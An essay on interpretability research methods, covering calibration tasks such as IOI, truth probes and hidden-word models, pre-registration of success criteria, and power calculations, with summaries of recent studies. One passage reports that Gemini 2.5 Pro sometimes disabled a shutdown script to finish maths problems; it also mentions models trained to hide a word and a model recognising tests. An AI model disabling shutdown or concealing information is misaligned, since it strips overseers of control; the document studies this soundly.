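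David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) objects that researchers can't anticipate every important discovery when they set practical goals. Bau compares interpretability to the telescope, which had obvious military uses before Galileo pointed it at Jupiter. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too few now do practical work.

Proxy tasks and problems with known answers serve different purposes in testing a method. Subtracting a direction from Claude's activations usefully changed its behaviour, but this doesn't explain how Claude recognises a test. A method could also explain the IOI circuit perfectly and still be no help in monitoring a current model.

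### The replications that Nanda now suggests

In a September 2025 guide, Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, still advised newcomers to replicate a paper and then extend it, and to learn activation patching on a simple model such as GPT-2 small. But he listed toy algorithmic tasks and IOI-style circuit analysis among the field's past fads, because finding a circuit rarely led to deeper insight. His suggested first projects include work on refusal directions, truth probes and models trained to hide a word.

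A refusal direction is a direction in a chat model's activations that largely controls whether the model declines a harmful request. Researchers can use refusal to test whether a method that finds heads affecting a single next word in indirect object identification (IOI) can also find a direction that changes whole replies. They can also test whether changing that direction affects harmless requests.

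Truth probes use a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. Testing a probe on kinds of statement it wasn't trained on shows whether the method still works there, which the standard IOI prompts can't test. Labelling statements as true or false doesn't depend on any theory of the model, so errors are easy to count. But even a very accurate probe may detect something that only correlates with truth, and the model may not use that information.

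Researchers can train a model to hide a word, then test whether an interpretability method helps someone discover it. In indirect object identification, the researcher already knows the two candidate names and only has to explain how the model chooses between them. With a hidden word, the person who trained the model knows the answer but can keep it from the investigator. The investigator can also compare the results of any internal method with what they learn by questioning the model.

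### Matching the problem to the technique

The best calibration problem resembles the planned study in what the method examines and what the model has to produce. Some mismatch will always remain:

| Planned technique | Calibration problem | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | Modular addition | The network has only one task, and its answer consists of waves |
| Head-level patching | IOI in GPT-2 small | Heads in many newer models share keys and values |
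| Feature dictionaries | Greater-than in GPT-2 small, then a model that hides a word | Greater-than has no complete list of true features, and a deliberately trained secret may be unusually easy to find |
| Probes | True and false statements | Simple factual errors differ from deliberate deception |
| Explanations of long reasoning | A prompt with a planted instruction that is known to change the answer | The cause is known, but the steps between it and the answer are not |

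The last row needs a different kind of problem because modular addition, induction and IOI all end with a single predicted token. One of the DeepMind team's investigations suggests how to build such a problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

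A researcher could plant a similar conflict, confirm over many runs that removing it changes the model's behaviour, and then check whether the method identifies it. Many runs are needed because a model can reason differently each time it gets the same prompt. An instruction that doesn't affect the answer would serve as a negative control.

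## Setting the criteria of success before the experiment

A researcher who tests a new method on IOI can choose among many metrics, ablation types, prompt sets and thresholds. Suppose a useless method has a 5 percent chance of passing any one of 20 tests built from these choices. If the tests are independent, it has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of passing at least one. Real tests overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a researcher who picks the criterion after seeing all 20 results will often find one that the method passes.

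This can happen without dishonesty. People are right to suspect the metric and try another after a poor result, but few look as hard for faults after a good one. Researchers can usually find another defensible setting to try, and Mahale found that on IOI it often gives a different answer.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on the researcher's choices. Its example is anchoring, where an estimate shifts towards a number mentioned beforehand. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis, the effect in language models ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could pick three models that happen to agree and present them as a check on robustness. Vaccaro argues that the risk is greatest where extra runs take little effort and many choices are defensible. Experiments on GPT-2 small meet both conditions,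 and a run takes seconds.

### What to record in advance

Pre-registration means making a dated record of hypotheses, measures and thresholds before seeing the results. Confirmatory work tests a hypothesis against the recorded criteria, while exploratory work looks for hypotheses worth testing. The same experiment can be either, depending on when the researcher chose the criteria.

A fixed threshold also stops a researcher from weakening a failed claim without saying so. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, credits three of its most useful results to failures that its thresholds made unmistakable. One of these results was that attribution patching scores ran opposite to measured patching effects near the end of training.

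The record should include the smallest effect of interest, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, because with enough prompts even a difference of 0.01 logits becomes statistically significant. It should also include a stopping rule, which states when data collection ends. If a researcher tests for significance after every 100 prompts, up to 500, and stops at the first significant result, a useless method passes about 14 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

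Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, fixed both before studying sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. Holonomy is, roughly, how much the space of activations twists around a point. Richards predicted more of it in planes defined by two active features than in planes that pair an active feature with an inactive one. The study had 2,340 measurements, and Richards analysed them once, with no option to add more. The verdict on each prediction depended on its 95 percent confidence interval:

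- **Corroborated:** the whole interval is above the smallest effect of interest.
- **Falsified:** the whole interval is below it.
- **Inconclusive:** the interval includes it.
- **Undefined:** the data don't allow the comparison.

The result was the reverse of the prediction, with about 25 percent less holonomy in the planes with two active features. Without the record, it would have been easy to present this as the expected result. The outcome of a separate prediction about the order of three kinds of plane was undefined because Richards could not match all three in size.

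Vaccaro reports that registered studies of human behaviour tend to have smaller effects and more null results than unregistered ones. This is consistent with registration reducing selective reporting, though people who register their studies may also choose different questions.

### Forty-two predictions about a forgotten rule

In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) studied small language models that learn a rule during training and then lose it. They trained a transformer with 11.5 million parameters on web text. By step 925 it ranked "she" above "he" after "Sue cried because", and was right on 94 percent of such prompts. By step 3,500 its accuracy was near zero, although the training data still contained evidence for the rule. Models trained on simple stories, where such evidence is much more common, kept the rule.

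Li and Sreedhar recorded 42 predictions and published the outcome of each:

| Subject of the predictions | Passed | Failed | Unscoreable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Which rules survive in which corpus | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Public models | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| How much evidence a rule needs | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Internal preference for "she" over "he" | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Destroying the rule | 3 | 0 | 2 |
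| Restoring the rule | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Timing of the restoration | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Destroying a second rule | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| New sentence patterns | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 12 | 8 |

Li and Sreedhar treated a prediction as unscoreable if a validity check failed. One check required edits to the training data to leave unrelated abilities intact. One edit destroyed the rule in all three models, as predicted, but it also damaged unrelated abilities in two of them, so they did not count the result as a pass.

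Li and Sreedhar predicted that adding evidence for the rule to the web text would restore the rule, but none of the three models recovered at any dose, and this failed prediction became a main finding. For the second rule, the choice between "a" and "an", they changed "an" to "a" before half of the words that begin with a vowel, which left the evidence for and against the rule about equal. They predicted that at least two of the three models would keep an accuracy of 0.8, but the models scored 0.76, 0.69 and 0.55.

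Li and Sreedhar left two terms undefined in the record until they scored the predictions. One was "within noise", which they then set at plus or minus 0.05. This conflicts with their abstract, where they describe every confirmatory threshold as registered in advance. The delay probably didn't affect the verdict, because the relevant averages stayed between 0.98 and 1.00.

Registering a prediction also doesn't correct a faulty measure. Both predictions about how much evidence a rule needs failed, and Li and Sreedhar then found that their counting program had missed every girl's name in the web text. A simpler count fits the results better, but they chose it after seeing those results, so they treat it as a hypothesis and plan to test it on 18 training runs that they have set aside and not yet examined.

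### Separating registered from later analyses

In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied Mamba, a family of language models that carry a compressed memory through the text instead of attending to earlier tokens. A gate controls how strongly each token changes the memory. In Mamba-2, some heads have gates that respond unusually strongly to boundary tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text. They call this a state sink. They asked whether the model depends on those heads in particular.

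They registered a grid of 12,096 experiments, which is 4 models × 6 interventions × 7 sets of components × 6 sets of layers × 4 tasks × 3 seeds. They ran half of them and postponed two of the tasks, as the registration allowed. An appendix sorts the work into three groups:

| Status | Work |
|---|---|
| Registered before the grid ran | The grid and its main predictions |
| Added as dated amendments before running | A comparison with Pythia transformers and a test of retrieving facts from long texts |
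| Added during revision | Four further controls and a comparison of intervening on the gate and on the output |

One registered prediction was that at least three of four existing measures of the state sink would pick out components that had an overlap above 0.4 with those picked out by Jiang and Zhang's own measure. The actual overlap was 0.07 to 0.15, and chance alone would give about 0.05.

The finding in the title comes from the last group. Jiang and Zhang chose a second set of 254 heads, only 13 of which were also in the first set, in the larger Mamba-2 model. Removing the first set raised the loss just after the start of a text by 1.70 more than removing random heads did, and removing the second raised it by 2.40 more. The introduction describes the evidence as a pre-registered grid, so a reader who skips the appendix could easily assume that this comparison was part of it.

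The effect is large and occurs in both sizes of model that Jiang and Zhang tested, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But analyses chosen late can be sensitive to small decisions. For a different set of heads in the smaller model, the effect on predicting line breaks changed from −1.08 to +0.11 when they changed the rule for drawing the random heads. A preregistered replication on another model would be a fair test of the claim in the title.

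### Frozen thresholds and recorded confidence

Model merging adds the weight changes from two fine-tuned models to the original model to combine their skills, but sometimes the merged model loses abilities instead. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026) examines one suspected cause, the cross-term. This is the part of the merged model's internal values that remains after subtracting the separate effects of the two weight changes.

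Zhu fixed 81 predictions, along with the thresholds, layers, doses and controls, before collecting the data for each. The controls moved the internal values as far as removing the cross-term did, but in other directions, such as a random one. Each change to the plan was saved as a new numbered version. One version came after the first results, but it kept the verdicts on those results and set criteria only for experiments that had not begun.

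Removing the cross-term did not repair the merged models on any of the registered tests. Zhu had also predicted, with 60 percent confidence, that the model's layers would generate more of the cross-term on plain prompts than on prompts inside an instruction template. The opposite happened with all three seeds.

Of the first 14 predictions, seven held, four failed and three held in part. Zhu gave a numerical confidence for ten of them, averaging 60 percent. Five of those ten held and one held in part, so Zhu's confidence was about right, although ten predictions is a small sample. Recording confidence also helps readers judge how demanding a test was, because they learn little when a prediction the researcher was sure of holds.

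Some of the criteria were easy to meet. Zhu concedes that chance alone will satisfy a requirement that three seeds agree in the predicted direction one time in eight, so some of the 81 may have passed without a real effect.

Familiarity with a measurement doesn't make its results easy to predict. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), a study of prompt optimisation, recorded 18 predictions after long experience with the same measurements. Five held, four partly held and nine failed.

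### Who keeps the record

Li and Sreedhar and Zhu kept their registrations in records they controlled. Such records are weaker evidence than an independent registration, because the owner of a repository can alter its dates or rewrite its history. Nothing suggests that they did so, but readers have to trust that they didn't.

*Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) acknowledges this limit, describing its registration as local timestamps and hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if the file changes. The hash can show that a plan is unaltered, but it proves the plan's date only if someone else received the hash at the time.

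An independent registry such as the Open Science Framework records the date on which the criteria were registered. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of AI evaluations, used the Open Science Framework and notes that the timestamp precedes the preprint. For a confirmatory test, the timestamp must precede the results.

Researchers can misremember what they planned. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) checked its own claims of pre-registration and found that one "pre-registered risk" had no dated record from before the result. Mahale guarded against hindsight by drafting two abstracts before the main run, one for each possible outcome. Such precautions are voluntary. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI research venues did not require pre-registration as of October 2025.

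### A complete plan for one method

Suppose a researcher has invented a fast way to score attention heads and wants to use it on a new task. The thresholds below are made up, and a real plan would base them on a pilot with separate prompts.

For each head, the method estimates how much the logit difference would fall if the head were removed. The researcher turns this into a score:

head score = average estimated fall / standard deviation of the logit difference across prompts

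The average logit difference is close to zero in an untrained network. Dividing by it, though more usual, would inflate every score there and spoil the negative control.

The targets are nine heads from the published circuit: three name movers, four S-inhibition heads and two negative name movers. The negative name movers should have negative scores. The backup heads are not targets, since methods that test one head at a time often miss them.

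| Step | Criterion | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reproduce the behaviour | The average logit difference is within 0.2 of 3.56 on 1,000 prompts from the original templates | The prompts, tokens or positions are probably wrong, and the method is still untested |
| 2. Recover the known heads | At least seven of the nine targets score above 0.05 in size with the right sign, and at most six of the 118 heads outside the circuit exceed 0.05 | The method misses known heads, or it flags too many others |
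| 3. Fail on untrained weights | Over five random initialisations, an average of at most two of the 144 heads exceed 0.05 in size | The method can produce positive results without any learned mechanism |
| 4. Hold under two ablation types | At least six targets pass both with mean values and with values from single prompts | The result depends on the ablation, so the claim must name it |
| 5. Beat a simple baseline | The method's circuit matches the model more closely than one found by ablating each head in turn | The method has no demonstrated advantage in accuracy |
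| 6. Run the new task | Criteria written before this step | The method may not suit the task, or the hypothesis about the task may be wrong |

The tolerance in step 1 is wide enough to allow for ordinary sampling error but narrow enough to detect a different set of prompts, such as Gong and colleagues' set, which gave an average of 2.57. If this step fails, the researcher can fix the code freely, because no head scores exist yet that could bias the changes.

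If the method misses all four S-inhibition heads in step 2, it may detect only heads that write directly to the output. If it flags many heads outside the published circuit, that circuit may be incomplete, but the researcher can't count the extra heads as a success without separate evidence.

Both ablation types in step 4 use the three-name prompts, so they test the same task, whereas zero ablation would change it. A method that fails step 5 may still be useful if it is much faster, but that claim needs its own criterion.

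The researcher runs the steps in order and stops at the first failure. The method has to pass every step, so adding one makes it less likely to succeed by luck, unlike choosing the best of several tests, which increases that chance. After step 2, any change to the method requires a new dated plan and new prompts.

Testing on new prompts doesn't fully prevent overfitting, because the nine target heads stay the same. A researcher who adjusts a method 30 times until it finds those heads has fitted it to the known answer. The plan should therefore state how many versions the researcher tried on IOI, just as researchers using Vaccaro's template for experiments with AI agents report how many prompts they tried in the pilot.

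Completing the first five steps makes a failure on the new task easier to interpret. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a probe failed a registered test on 293 pairs of prompts. The model could do the task, but it was unclear whether the information was missing from its activations or the probe could not read it. A method that has already recovered known heads is less likely to be the cause of such a failure.

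### How many prompts the comparison needs

In step 5, the researcher keeps the 20 highest-ranked heads from each method and ablates the others. The researcher then measures each circuit's error on every prompt, which is how far its logit difference is from the full model's. The improvement on a prompt is the baseline's error minus the new method's error. Using the same prompts for both methods cancels much of the variation between easy and hard prompts.

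The number of prompts needed for this paired comparison is:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²

Here s is the standard deviation of the improvement across prompts, and d is the smallest effect of interest. The 1.96 limits false positives to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a true improvement of size d. With an assumed s of 1.5 and d of 0.2 logits:

n = (2.8 × 1.5 / 0.2)² = 21² = 441

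The required number of prompts is sensitive to both assumptions. It rises from 441 to 784 if s is 2, or to 1,764 if d is instead halved to 0.1.

This calculation assumes that the method passes if the 95 percent interval for its average improvement lies above zero. Richards's stricter rule requires the whole interval to lie above 0.2. Under that rule, with 441 prompts, a method would need a true improvement of 0.4 to have an 80 percent chance of passing.

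The formula also treats the prompts as independent, which prompts from 15 templates are not. If the new method does well on one sentence about a long argument, it will probably do well on the same sentence with other names. A standard correction gives the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of prompts per template, and r is the correlation between improvements on prompts from the same template. With 441 prompts from 15 templates, m is 29.4. If r is 0.1, the effective number of prompts is 115, and the smallest improvement that the researcher has an 80 percent chance of detecting rises from 0.2 to 0.39.

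Generating more prompts from the same templates helps very little, because the effective number of prompts can't exceed 15 / 0.1, or 150. The researcher needs more templates. Ten prompts from each of 84 templates would give 840 prompts and an effective number of about 442. The templates should also differ in substance, whereas four in the original set differ only in their opening words.

If the researcher has to use the original 15 templates, it is safest to average the improvement within each template and treat the 15 averages as the data. Jiang and Zhang similarly don't count experiments in their grid as independent replications if they share a model, a text corpus or a set of heads.

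### Exploration and understanding

Researchers often can't write such a plan at the start of a project because they don't yet know which behaviour is interesting or which metric captures it. A plan written too early would commit them to a poor question. *Reproducibility* also cites evidence that pre-registration can lengthen projects and add stress, although researchers who have used it generally recommend it.

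Nanda's 2025 post *How I Think About My Research Process* helps researchers decide when a plan is worth the effort. It divides research into four stages: choosing a problem, exploration, understanding and writing up. Researchers try to gain information during exploration, then test a specific hypothesis in the understanding stage.

Researchers don't need criteria of success while they are exploring, because they don't yet have a claim to test. Someone exploring IOI might plot attention patterns, swap names, and try four metrics before dropping three. Nanda says this stage often takes more than half of a project. The researcher should still keep a log of what they tried, and set aside some templates without looking at them.

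Researchers should fix the criteria once they can state a hypothesis and name a result that would count against it. "Something interesting happens in layer 8" is too vague to test, but they can test the prediction that removing four specific heads lowers the logit difference by at least 1.0 more than removing four random heads from the same layers. They should record that prediction before testing it on the unseen templates.

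Projects often move back and forth between exploring and testing. If the test fails, the researcher can explore the same data to find out why, but any new hypothesis has to be tested on fresh data. *Before the Choice* followed this rule. After the probe failed, its test set could no longer be used to choose new methods, and the follow-up study examined why the probe had failed instead of trying again to confirm the original hypothesis.

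The objection is weakest for calibration, because earlier researchers have already explored the problem. For IOI, they have published the expected logit difference, the important heads and the usual effect sizes, so someone testing a method can fix most of the criteria at the start. On a proxy task, the researcher should at least choose the task and its metric before comparing methods, since otherwise they may pick whichever ones favored their own method.
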